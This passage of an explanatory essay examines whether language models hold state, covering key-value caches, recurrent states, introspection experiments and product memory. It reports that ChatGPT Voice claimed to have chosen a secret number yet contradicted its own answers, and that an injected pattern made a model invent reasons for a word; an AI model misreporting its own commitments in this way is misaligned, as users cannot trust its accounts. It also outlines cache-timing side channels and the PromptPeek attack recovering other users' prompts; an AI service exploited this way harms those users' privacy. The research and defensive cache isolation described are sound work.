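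To fit more agents, Shkolnikov stores each number in the cache in 4 bits instead of 16. Including the extra numbers used for scaling, the cache shrinks to 28% of its former size. The laptop's 10.2 GB for caches then holds 24 agents at 4,096 tokens each, up from 6.

### What response times reveal

A server's response time can reveal whether it has recently processed the same text, because it answers faster when it has. Hu and colleagues measured the difference on real conversations, where the first token took 0.11 seconds with the cache and 0.72 without. For questions about long documents, the figures were 0.92 and 7.95 seconds. Suppose two people at one company use the same assistant, and one of them submits a confidential draft. If the other sends a request that begins with the same text and gets an unusually quick reply, they can infer that someone has sent it before. They may not even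 need to time the reply, since providers report how many input tokens came from the cache.

The first person's call has then left a trace that the second can observe, even if the wording of both replies is unchanged. Attackers can do more than confirm a guess. Shkolnikov cites PromptPeek, an attack on shared caches that recovered 99% of other users' prompts.

Providers limit this by not sharing cache entries between customers. Two organisations that send the same instructions to OpenAI each pay for their own first write. Microsoft separates caches by subscription. According to Lockwood, Anthropic shared entries across a whole organisation until 2026, when it limited sharing to a workspace.

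All these boundaries separate accounts, but one account may serve thousands of people. A company that runs a public chatbot through a single account has to separate its own users, for instance with OpenAI's cache keys. Google Cloud advises developers to confine cached prompts and outputs to each user's session, so that an agent can't reuse one person's credentials for another.

### Traces of earlier computation

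Halfway through a reply, the cache and the latest token together meet the engineers' definition of state. The server could delete the text of the conversation then without affecting how the model continues.

The transcript also meets the definition, since anyone with the weights can rebuild the cache from it. But a sentence in the transcript affects the next word only after the model has converted it into keys and values. Later steps read these numbers, which earlier steps computed. This is the strongest reason to call the cache, rather than the transcript, the model's state.

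The cache is also tied to one model. An application can send a transcript to any model, but normally only the model that produced the vectors can use them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns users of the company's coding tool that switching models mid-session causes a slow turn, because the new model has to process the history itself. Some closely related models can share caches. Lockwood mentions DroidSpeak, a Microsoft Research project that reuses caches across versions of a model that differ only in their final training.

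OpenAI and Anthropic both let a programmer prepare the cache before the first user arrives. The server processes the instructions, stores the vectors and returns an empty reply. In the notation of a stateful system, *y* is blank and the only result is the new state *s′*. The call's only purpose is to change how the server handles the next call, so it would be odd to describe it without mentioning state.

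Shkolnikov goes further and calls the cache "persistent working memory", comparing it to a workspace that remains after someone switches to another task. In Shkolnikov's system, an agent's cache accumulates from one phase of a negotiation or debate to the next.

Some services, however, do not carry over everything the model has computed. Anthropic caches the content of a request but not the response. When the user writes again, the application sends the reply back as input, and the server computes and stores new keys and values for it. The next turn uses these new vectors, and the ones computed as the model wrote the reply are gone. If the cache is a continuous inner record of the conversation, then in this service the model's own words enter that record only when the application sends them back.

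### What is lost when a cache is lost

The standard reply is that losing a cache changes cost and delay but not what the model can do. Servers routinely lose caches when entries expire or are removed to make room for other conversations, and in heavy traffic a request may go to a machine that never had the cache. The conversation can continue in each case. Anthropic tells customers that the response is identical with or without caching. OpenAI says only that caching doesn't change how the model generates tokens, which allows for the usual variation between identical requests.

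If the server loses the cache but the application still has the text, the next reply is slower. The conversation can't continue if the application loses the text, even if the server still has the cache, because the server in these services finds a cache entry by matching it against the text of the request. The cache can't supply a fact that is missing from the request, so it is a poor candidate for what lets a chatbot resume a conversation.

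This argument depends on the request containing everything, which isn't the case with one of Google's named caches. A customer can store a long video in the cache and then send only the name of the cache and a question. If the cache expires and the customer has kept no copy of the video, the model can no longer answer. The same is true of Norgren's stream of prices if nobody records the data elsewhere. In such systems the cache serves as a memory store, and the standard reply holds only as long as someone has the original data.

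The cache can be state even though it is replaceable, just as an adding machine's running total is. The time needed to rebuild it can also matter. Shkolnikov's laptop takes nearly three minutes to rebuild a 32,000-token cache but little more than a second to use one already in memory, so an assistant that must reply within two seconds needs the cache. The cache makes no difference to what the model can do only if that means what it can do given enough time.

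The reply's last assumption is that processing the text again gives the same vectors. On ordinary servers it does, apart from tiny rounding differences that can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Compression weakens the assumption. Shkolnikov tested three models with 4-bit caches and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of text get worse. Perplexity fell by 0.7% for Gemma, which is within the noise, and rose by 2.8% for Llama and 3.0% for DeepSeek. If a server stored some conversations this way and processed others afresh at full precision, the same transcript could get a slightly different answer depending on whether its cache was stored or recomputed.

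## Whether the cache holds anything that the text does not

People who call the model stateless and people who call the cache its state can agree that a server with the full text can rebuild a lost cache. They disagree about whether the stored keys and values contain anything that the text does not.

### Why the same text gives the same cache

Each key and value depends only on the fixed weights and on the tokens up to its own position. Chance enters only when the server picks the next token, and that token then becomes part of the text. With exact arithmetic, therefore,

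C = h(w, x)

where *C* is the cache, *w* the weights, *x* the tokens so far and *h* the fixed procedure that computes the cache from them. Seeing the cache would therefore not improve the next-token predictions of someone who already had the weights and the transcript. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, conclude that the cache "contains no information beyond the tokens it was computed from".

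*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares generation with and without a cache in six open-weight models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 tokens each way, always taking the most probable token, and the two texts were identical every time. The paper also rebuilds the cached keys and values from the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to, and calls the cache "entirely redundant". But saved residual vectors are also an internal record of earlier computation, so rebuilding the cache from them does not show that the text is enough. Only the runs without a cache show that, because they started again from the text.

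Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, seem to find the opposite. They gave three open-weight models school mathematics problems and let them write up to 128 tokens. In 16-bit arithmetic, the runs with and without a cache produced different text in every case, even when the software always took the most probable token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the differences disappeared. The cause is the rounding effect that Thinking Machines described. Shorter replies or a different order of addition may explain why Qasim and colleagues saw none of it. The cached runs also scored higher in eight of nine combinations of model and sampling method, but the 32-bit result suggests that this too came from rounding rather than from anything useful in the cache.

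### Work that the words do not show

The recomputation argument shows that the cache adds nothing to the text in the sense that the text determines the cache. It doesn't follow that later steps use only the information stated in the text. The phrase "the thousandth prime number" determines the number 7,919, but someone who has 7,919 written down can immediately answer questions that would take someone with only the phrase a long time. A language model has a stricter limit, because each token goes through a fixed number of layers once. A later token can use the results of work at earlier positions, but it may not have enough layers to redo that work.

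Filler text provides some evidence that the cache can hold information that the text does not. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites experiments by Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts. Counting contains no hint about the answer, so the gain has to come from computation at the extra positions, and attention can bring the results to the answer only through the keys and values stored there. The paper also reports gains in its own tests with several models, tasks and types of filler, though very long filler eventually reduced accuracy. An earlier study that used full stops as filler in commercial models found no benefit, so the ability to use filler may be fairly recent.

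This is consistent with the recomputation argument. If the server deletes the cache and processes the same question and filler again, the model gets the same help. It loses that help if someone cuts the "meaningless" counting from the transcript.

### Changing the cache and leaving the words alone

A more direct test is to alter the stored numbers without changing the text. Lindsey (2026) ran this test on Claude models at Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effects. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When the next message asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident.

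In other runs, Lindsey added a pattern associated with "bread" to the model's activations (the numbers passing through its layers) at the tokens of the original sentence. The model then called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, a pattern for another random word had less effect. Adding the matching pattern only after the reply, at the question about whether the word was an accident, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on numbers it had computed before "bread" appeared in the text.

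Lindsey describes two ways a model could judge whether a word was its own. It could work out afresh what it would have said, or it could consult a representation of its intended reply left over from the earlier turn. The experiment doesn't fully distinguish between them. If the added pattern made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, a model working out its reply afresh from those altered positions would also find "bread" likely. On either account, though, in the later turn the model used the altered vectors as well as the words.

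Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, isolated the cache more cleanly with an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added a concept's pattern only while the model built the cache for the first exchange. They then removed it, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and measured the probability of "yes". They had written the first two messages and the start of the final reply in advance, so the text was the same with and without the pattern.

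When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might read its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The experimenters also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, and read the answer from a layer near the end of the model. With nine equally likely concepts, a perfect answer carries log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information, and the best prompt gave 1.66. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread".

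The effect depends heavily on the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document that helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also changed the answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues in which models could not reliably tell altered activations from matching changes to the input, and accept that their own results may show only that the pattern persists, without the model recognising it as an intervention.

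That is a serious problem for claims about introspection but a smaller one for claims about state, because when every word is the same and the answers differ, the difference has to come from the cache. The result also bears on an objection by Zakharova, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, who argues in *Missing the Subject* that a model's reports about itself rest on public text that could equally support judgments about another system. In these runs, the public text did not indicate whether there had been an injection. The result does not affect Zakharova's separate argument that there is no lasting subject to introspect.

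These experiments show that information can travel through the cache without appearing in the text. They don't establish how much does so in ordinary conversations, where nobody adds patterns to the activations.

### Secret numbers and secret words

Games with a secret are a more natural test. When a model says that it has thought of a number, the number is either in its cache or nowhere, and the recomputation argument does not rule out the cache. If the text and the weights lead the model to represent 37 as it writes "I have one", the 37 is in the cache, and a server that rebuilds the cache will rebuild the 37 too. Kocakir and Ugurdag therefore go slightly too far in writing that an unwritten decision leaves no trace in the hardware. The cache cannot, however, hold a random choice that never affected a token, because calculating keys and values involves no chance.

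*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a model hosting the game from the public conversation alone can't both leave more than one word possible and answer guesses faithfully to its secret word. Suppose the visible letters are C, A and a blank, so that "cat" and "car" both fit, and the player guesses T. The host has to say yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "car". A model that has only the conversation has the same probabilities of replying yes or no in either case, so it can't be right in both.

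The proof applies to a secret that could have been either word. But a model that always settled on "cat" after this opening would answer every guess consistently, and a player who didn't know this could not tell from the conversation that the word was predetermined. So the theorem does not rule out a secret that the text and the weights determine together. Experiments are needed to find out whether models form such secrets.

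Baldelli and colleagues played four turns of Hangman and then split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted all the answers so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The table gives the share of 50 games that each model passed.

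| What the model could use | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| The conversation and Mem0, a system that retrieves stored facts | 2% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| The conversation and all its earlier private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| The conversation and a short private note, rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

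The models can evidently play the game when the word is written down where they can read it. When they have only the public conversation, they rarely keep to one word, although the design of the cache does not prevent them from doing so.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a simpler test on 17 models from 2024 and 2025. The opening told the model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and a fixed reply said that it had. The experimenters then asked about a single number, with 200 separate trials for each. A model that has settled on one number and answers honestly must satisfy

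P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they answered no to almost everything. A sum near 1 does not prove that there is a number, either. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

With most of the randomness in its replies turned off, this version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in about 90% of trials and almost never to other numbers. This could be because the text had already determined 7 as the secret number before anyone asked about it, or because the model tends to say yes whenever someone suggests 7. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

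In another of their games, the model had to choose an object and answer questions such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object. Yet when they told the model which object to use at every step, and gave it the correct rankings of size and weight, it still contradicted itself in 145 games. Many of the contradictions must therefore come from errors in comparing the objects.

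Kocakir and Ugurdag tested a current product, ChatGPT Voice, in November 2026. In their game, the assistant had to think of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it had to say how many digits were in the right place and how many were correct but misplaced. In all five games, the assistant said that it had picked a number but contradicted itself between its fourth and seventh answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed that number, the assistant said that only two digits were in the right place.

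Scoring these guesses is hard for a model, so some contradictions could be mistakes about a number it had actually chosen. How the games ended makes this less likely. In four of the five games, the assistant named a number that contradicted at least four of the answers it had given, and in one of those the number contradicted all eight. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten.

Consistent answers would not have proved that there was a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that has no secret number and answers each guess as if it had just drawn one at random from those still possible. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against it, the same as against an honest host. Splitting the conversation would expose such a host, since the branches would end with different numbers.

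### Passing a cache to another model

When two models work together, one usually writes text for the other to read. Passing the cache directly is useful only if it holds something that the text leaves out. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that a second model can use and merge it with the second model's own cache. The combination was 6.4 to 14.2% more accurate on average than the individual models. It was also about 3.1 to 5.4% more accurate than exchanging text, and 2.5 times as fast.

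The sender's cache depends on the sender's weights as well as the text, which helps explain the improvement. The sender can recompute the cache from the text, so the cache is redundant for it. The receiver doesn't have those weights, so even if it reads the same text, the cache gives it the results of another model's training applied to that text. Some of the improvement may also come from what the connecting network learned, since that network is trained too.

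This method matches the caches token by token, so both models must have read the same text. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) extends this to models with different contexts by condensing the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size block. Transfer between some models needs no training. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions, so *Think Before You Speak* (2026) inserts one model's cache directly into the same layers of the other. Matching dimensions make the transfer possible, but they don't guarantee that both models use the numbers in the same way.

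### When the cache no longer matches the text

The recomputation argument assumes that the server still has every token that went into the cache, but servers and applications often remove some of them. To save memory, a server may evict entries, deleting the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant. Qasim and colleagues tried five eviction methods and found that the output matched that of the full cache on only 5 to 28% of tokens. The server can recompute the missing entries if it has kept the text; otherwise, that part of the state is permanently lost.

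*Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (Poudel, 2025) shows that the position of the tokens left in the cache also matters. Poudel ran long conversations on Llama 3 8B, which can handle 8,192 tokens, and kept the cache between turns. One method, set to keep the 99% of tokens that received the most attention, still sometimes led to repetitive nonsense. Another kept only the first 2,000 tokens. When asked for a business pitch late in one conversation, the model wrote a sensible one from those 2,000 tokens. With the full cache, which by then held over 8,000 tokens, it repeated the request.

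Poudel's explanation is that Llama encodes position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. When the server removes scattered tokens and closes the gaps, the remaining keys keep their original rotations, so the distances between tokens no longer make sense. The evidence is from one model and a few examples, most of them close to the model's length limit. In the two cases where Poudel gives token counts, the cache also shrank by about 5%, not 1%, so it is hard to say how small a cut does harm.

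No text would produce a cache with entries missing from the middle. Processing the full transcript would give more entries, and processing a shortened transcript would give different ones, because the surviving keys and values still reflect the removed tokens. Shkolnikov's 4-bit caches are a milder case, since processing the text again gives slightly different numbers.

The mismatch is also a problem for anyone who wants a model to forget something. Suppose a conversation of 10,000 tokens has a phone number at tokens 1,001 to 1,010, and the user asks to have it removed. The entries for the first 1,000 tokens are unaffected. But the model computed the 8,990 later entries from a context that included the number, and *KVEraser* (2026) calls such entries "contaminated". To erase the number exactly, the server has to reprocess everything after it. *Memory as a cache* (2026) proposes a different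 architecture that stores blocks of text separately, so that removing one leaves the others valid.

*MEMENTO* (2026) provides the best evidence that contaminated entries sometimes contain information the model can use, though they need not. Its model reasons in blocks and writes a short summary after each one. The software then hides the block from all later tokens but keeps the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still see the block. The model scored 66.1% on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

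In the comparison run, the software discarded those entries and recomputed them from the prompt and the summaries alone, and the score fell 15 points to 50.8%. Later steps could read the summaries in both runs, but only the original entries carried traces of the hidden reasoning. Some of the loss may come from giving the model entries unlike the ones it normally works with, but a drop this large is hard to explain if only the summaries' words mattered.

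The recomputation argument still holds here, because the full text, including the hidden blocks, would reproduce the original entries. But the argument supports the stateless view only while someone keeps the full text. Once part of the text is gone, the cache can be the only place where some results of the earlier computation remain.

### An experiment that would decide more

The obvious experiment is to run a conversation up to the point where the model says it has chosen a secret word, then continue it many times, half from the saved cache and half from a cache recomputed from the transcript. With a complete transcript and exact arithmetic, the two groups must behave alike because their caches are the same. On ordinary 16-bit software they might not, and the results of Chodavarapu and Xu show how easily one could mistake rounding for memory. The experimenters would need 32-bit arithmetic,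 or a second set of recomputed copies to measure how much rounding alone changes the answers.

Comparing the copies within each group would be more informative. If 95 of 100 copies named the same word and gave answers that fitted it, the text and the weights would have determined a secret word, and both kinds of cache would contain it. To test whether the model had selected the word before the question, the experimenters could use Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' method. They would add a pattern for "dog" while the model writes that it has chosen, then remove the pattern and check whether later answers about individual letters fit "dog".

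The two groups could differ if the model first wrote its word in private reasoning and the software then removed that reasoning. One group would keep the cache entries for the visible reply that followed, and the other would recompute them without the reasoning. If only the first group could still name the word, the cache would hold a commitment that the remaining text lacks. *MEMENTO* made this comparison with mathematics problems, and Baldelli and colleagues split conversations about secret words, but neither combined the two.

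## Models that carry a fixed-size recurrent state

Several recent models keep a recurrent state in most of their layers instead of a key-value cache. A key-value cache stores a separate entry for each token, so it grows with the text. A recurrent state combines information from the tokens into a running summary, which changes with every token but stays the same size.

Developers use a fixed-size recurrent state to avoid the memory and time that a growing cache takes. NVIDIA (2025) gives this as the reason for replacing most of the attention layers in its Nemotron 3 models with Mamba-2 layers, a type of recurrent layer. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and replies of about 16,000, Nemotron 3 Nano had 3.3 times the throughput of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a transformer of similar size. The two models also differ in other ways, so the recurrent layers may not account for the whole gain.

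Models that combine recurrent and attention layers are called hybrids. IBM's Granite 4.0 has nine Mamba-2 layers for every transformer layer, according to The Decoder's *IBM's Granite 4.0 family of hybrid models uses much less memory*. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three layers of another recurrent type, Gated DeltaNet, for every attention layer. Kimi (2026) built its much larger Kimi K3 model on a variant of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention.

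### How a Gated DeltaNet layer updates its state

Each recurrent layer in Qwen3.5-2B has 16 heads, and each head has its own state, a table of 128 rows and 128 columns. Fu and colleagues write the update for one token as

S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S and S′ | The state before and after the token |
| k | The token's key, a vector of length 1 that determines where in the state the layer writes |
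| v | The token's value, which is what the layer writes |
| β | The writing strength, between 0 and 1 |
| α | The decay factor, between 0 and 1, which shrinks everything already in the state |
| I | The identity matrix, which leaves any table it multiplies unchanged |
| kkᵀ and kvᵀ | Tables made by multiplying each entry of the first vector by each entry of the second |

The layer uses its fixed weights to compute k, v, α and β from the vector it receives for the current token. To read the state, it computes a query q and takes qᵀS′, which is the sum of the state's rows, each multiplied by the matching entry of q.

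For example, suppose a state with two rows and two columns starts with all zeros, and α and β are both 1. The layer writes the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0). The table kvᵀ, which has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 0), becomes the new state. A query of (1, 0) returns 1 × (3, 1) + 0 × (0, 0) = (3, 1).

Now the layer writes (5, 2) under the same key. The table I − kkᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so multiplying the old state by it clears the first row and leaves the second unchanged. Adding kvᵀ puts (5, 2) in the first row, and the query (1, 0) returns (5, 2). Without the clearing step, it would return (8, 3), the sum of both values. With β = ½, the second write would have moved the stored value only halfway to (5, 2), giving (4, 1.5).

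After the overwrite, nothing in the state shows that (3, 1) was ever there. A key-value cache would still have both entries.

Facts can also interfere with one another. Suppose the layer next writes (0, 1) under the key (0, 1). This key is perpendicular to the first, so the first value is unaffected. But a third key must overlap with at least one of them, because a two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions. If the layer writes (13, 2) under the key (0.6, 0.8), it can read that value back exactly. However, the query (1, 0) now returns (11, 2) instead of (5, 2), and the query (0, 1) returns (8, 1) instead of (0, 1).

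Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), who introduced this update in *Gated Delta Networks*, call such interference "memory collisions". With keys of 128 numbers, a head can hold at most 128 perpendicular keys, and most prompts have many more tokens than that.

The decay factor, α, helps make room in the state for new information. Mamba-2 fades everything in the state at the same rate, even if only one item is out of date. An earlier design, DeltaNet, can replace a single item but can't quickly clear the state when the topic changes. Gated DeltaNet can do both, since an α near 0 clears the state and an α near 1 lets the model replace one item while keeping the rest. Kimi Delta Attention gives each dimension of the key its own decay factor, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains.

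Yang and colleagues also point out that the state can be treated as a small matrix of weights. If we ignore decay, each update is then one step of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The step reduces the squared difference between the value the state returns for a key and the value to be stored. In this limited sense, the layer learns as it processes text. However, the weights that determine the keys, values and gates stay fixed, and what the layer has learned is lost when the server discards the state.

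### What the state costs in exact recall

With 18 recurrent layers of 16 heads each, Qwen3.5-2B has a recurrent state of

18 × 16 × 128 × 128 = 4,718,592

numbers, whether the text is a sentence or a book. The model's other six layers use attention. According to the model card from Qwen, each has two key-value heads of 256 dimensions, so together they add 6 × 2 × 2 × 256 = 6,144 numbers to the cache for every token.

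| Tokens so far | Recurrent state | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 million numbers | 0.6 million |
| 768 | 4.7 million | 4.7 million |
| 10,000 | 4.7 million | 61 million |
| 262,144, the model's standard limit | 4.7 million | 1.6 billion |

If all 24 layers used attention of this kind, the cache would be four times as large.

A state this compact can't preserve every detail of a long text. Yang and colleagues hid a number in a long passage and asked a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model without attention layers to find it. The model's accuracy was 100% at about 1,000 tokens, 92% at 4,000 and 30% at 8,000. When they hid a long random identifier instead, accuracy was only 28% at 4,000 tokens. Larger models may do better, but the limit on perpendicular keys applies at any size. The attention layers in hybrid models make up for this weakness because they can look up individual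 tokens.

### Why a server can't resume from any point

If two prompts share their first 1,500 tokens, a server can cut the first prompt's key-value cache at almost exactly that point and reuse everything before it. It can't do this with a recurrent state, because the state after the first prompt's last token already includes the part that the second prompt doesn't share, and the server can't recover the earlier state from it.

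The server therefore has to save copies of the state along the way, and it can resume only from a saved copy. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that vLLM saves a copy every 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B. In the example, it would resume at token 1,056 and reprocess the other 444 shared tokens through every layer, including the attention layers, whose cache could have been reused for almost all of those tokens.

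Saving more copies uses a lot of memory, because each one takes 49.1 MiB for this model, regardless of prompt length. A 32 GiB cache has room for only about one or two hundred. Wang and Wang found that it is fairly easy to choose which copies to keep in conversations. In their tests, 79 to 100% of reusable tokens belonged to a shared opening that ended where an earlier turn did. Their system saves states at those points. It records the inputs to the recurrent layers while the model processes the prompt without interruption, then repeats only the state updates up to the chosen point. The resulting state is bit-for-bit identical to the original.

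Some servers approximate a missing state from the last few hundred tokens. One such method lowered accuracy by 13 to 17% with contexts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. The method kept the rest of the server's stored computation, so the loss suggests that the models had been using information the state carried from much earlier in the text.

### What the state contributes to a reply

In a hybrid model, both the key-value cache and the recurrent state carry information forward. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a method called split-prefill. The model first processes a context, such as a small dictionary or an instruction to answer only in French. The researchers then keep either the cache or the recurrent state, clear the other, and have the model process and answer a question.

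The table shows how often five models succeeded with only the state and with only the cache. With both, they looked up the right dictionary entry at least 99% of the time and used the right language at least 94% of the time.

| Model | Dictionary lookup, state / cache | Language, state / cache | Persona, state / cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% / 89% | 70% / 1% | 49% / 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% / 99% | 83% / 8% | 66% / 31% |
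| Kimi Linear 48B | 0% / 94% | 77% / 0% | 80% / 14% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0% / 64% | 79% / 1% | 28% / 6% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0% / 85% | 41% / 25% | 18% / 33% |

With only the cache, the models could usually find a stored fact but rarely followed the instruction about language. With only the recurrent state, they did the reverse. Adopting a persona, such as a pirate or a detective, also mostly depended on the state, except in the two larger Falcon-H1 models, where the cache alone did slightly better in one and clearly better in the other.

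In another test, Qwen3.5-9B was asked which language it was supposed to use. With only the cache, it named the language in English 90% of the time, so it could find the instruction, but it almost never answered in that language. With only the state, it named the language in that language 95% of the time, for example answering "Deutsch" instead of "German".

Clearing half of what a model normally uses could itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 99% of replies gave the dictionary value from the first context in the language of the second. In Falcon-H1-34B, about 71% did. No single text would produce such a combination, so this test isn't fully natural either, but the cache and the state each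 came from ordinary processing, and the two methods gave consistent results.

The state alone also led to a kind of false recognition seen in people. After reading a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a person may wrongly recall that "sleep" was on it. Given only the state, Qwen3.5-4B made this error on 87% of lists, compared with 10% when the missing word was unrelated to the list. Given only the cache, it never made this error. The state seems to preserve what the list was about better than which words were in it.

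The complete failure on dictionary lookup is more surprising, because models built only from recurrent layers can retrieve some facts. Hybrid models probably learn during training to rely on attention for exact lookup, so the failure doesn't show that the facts are absent from the state.

### Private facts in the state

Fu and colleagues tested directly whether the state contains facts. They gave Qwen3.5-2B invented histories in which a person had one of four private conditions, and trained a classifier to identify the condition from a small part of the recurrent state. Near the start of the conversation, the classifier was right for 84% of new people in one run and 89% in another, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

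They then continued the conversations on public topics and applied the same classifier without retraining it. After 24 such turns, it was still right for 42.2% of 128 people. In control conversations with the same public turns but a different private condition, it matched the original condition only 21.1% of the time, so the private fact had left a detectable trace. The conversations were under 1,000 tokens long, though, so the result is little evidence of whether traces last through hours of use.

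This is compatible with the split-prefill results. Picking one of four conditions with a trained classifier is much easier than producing an exact word. The classifier also reads the state directly, whereas the model can use only what its own layers can extract.

To test whether the model uses the information in its recurrent state, Fu and colleagues took pairs of conversations with the same public content but different private rules for answering a later request. Before the request arrived, they replaced the recurrent state in one conversation with the state from the other and left the key-value cache unchanged. They then compared the model's scores for the two answers the rules called for.

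In all 384 pairs, the transplant shifted the scores toward the answer required by the donor's rule. The shift averaged 1.81 logits, which multiplies the odds of the donor's answer against the original one by about six. The text and the cache were the same before and after the transplant, so the change came from the recurrent state. Copying a conversation's own state back into it had no effect. The shift was 2.28 logits when the request came immediately and 1.59 after 24 public turns. The cache still contained the original rule, so the shift did not necessarily change which answer ranked first.

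### When the text is gone

The recomputation argument also applies to recurrent states, but only as long as someone keeps the full text. Software could drop old text and carry the state forward. Suppose a user asks for answers in French at the start of a very long conversation, and the server later deletes that part of the text and its cache entries. The split-prefill results suggest that the model might keep answering in French, although it could no longer quote the request. Nothing in the remaining text would explain the French, and another conversation with the same remaining text could get a different reply.

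A server that keeps sessions open could create this situation, even though ordinary prefix caching doesn't, since each request there still contains the text. The server would have less reason to discard a fixed-size state than to discard a growing cache, because the state takes up the same space after a million tokens as after a thousand.

### Removing one fact

If a user asks a service to forget something, deleting it from the transcript doesn't remove it from a state that the server still uses. The state also has no separate entry for it that the server could delete.

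Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, used 40 synthetic administrative contexts to test several ways of removing one record from Kimi Linear, a hybrid with 20 recurrent and 7 attention layers. Besides asking the model for the deleted value, Ramesh simulated an attacker who already suspects the value and checks what probability the model assigns to it. In the last column, 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

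| Method | Exact answers, out of 40 | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the record in place | 40 | 1.000 |
| Tell the model to forget it | 33 | 1.000 |
| Hide the record's entries in the attention cache | 0 | 0.740 |
| Hide them and subtract the record's estimated effect on the state | 0 | 0.519 |
| Return to a state saved before the record and process the rest again | 0 | 0.500 |

Hiding the attention entries stopped the model from giving the answer, as one would expect if exact lookup depends on attention. But in many cases the attacker could still detect traces of the record.

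Subtracting a record's original effect from the state is inexact because the record also affects how the model processes later text. In a simplified example from Ramesh, the state is a single number, which is 2 with the record and 1 without it. The next token adds 1 only if the record is present, so the two states become 3 and 1. Subtracting the original difference of 1 from the first state leaves 2 instead of the correct 1. In one test on the real model, the states with and without a record still differed by 4.5% after 4,096 further tokens. Subtracting the original difference at that point increased the gap to 27.5%.

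Only reprocessing gave exactly the state the model would have had without the record, and it left the answers about other records intact. But reprocessing keeps the model's later replies unchanged, so a reply that repeated the deleted fact would put the fact back into the state.

To remove a fact exactly from either an attention cache or a recurrent state, the server must reprocess the text that followed it. With an attention cache, the server can always keep the entries from before the fact. With a recurrent state, it can start from that point only if it saved a copy of the state before processing the fact. If it has neither an early copy nor the text, it can remove the fact with certainty only by discarding the whole state.

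## The case that the deployed system remembers

In March, Alex tells a chatbot, "I can't eat gluten." In November, Alex starts a new conversation and asks it to find a restaurant near home for Friday. The message doesn't mention gluten, but the chatbot suggests places with gluten-free menus. Without the remark in March, the same message would have got a different answer, so the product has state by the ordinary test.

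People who hold the third view would add that the deployed system has memory. They define memory by its function, so a system remembers if it takes in information, keeps it and uses it later when relevant. It makes no difference to them whether the information was stored in a network's connections or in a row of a database.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, compares two replies to an identically worded question. A user asks what to buy so that the flashes in "my underwater photography setup" adjust their own brightness. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist. With memory, it names the user's camera, its waterproof housing and both models of flash, and recommends a particular trigger. OpenAI picked this example to advertise the feature, so it doesn't show how often memory helps, but it does show that earlier chats can change a reply.

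Users can try a rough version of the test themselves. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who opens a temporary chat can choose whether it draws on existing memories. The user could ask the same question several times with memories and several times without, to allow for chance. Temporary chats never add to memory, so earlier trials would not affect later ones.

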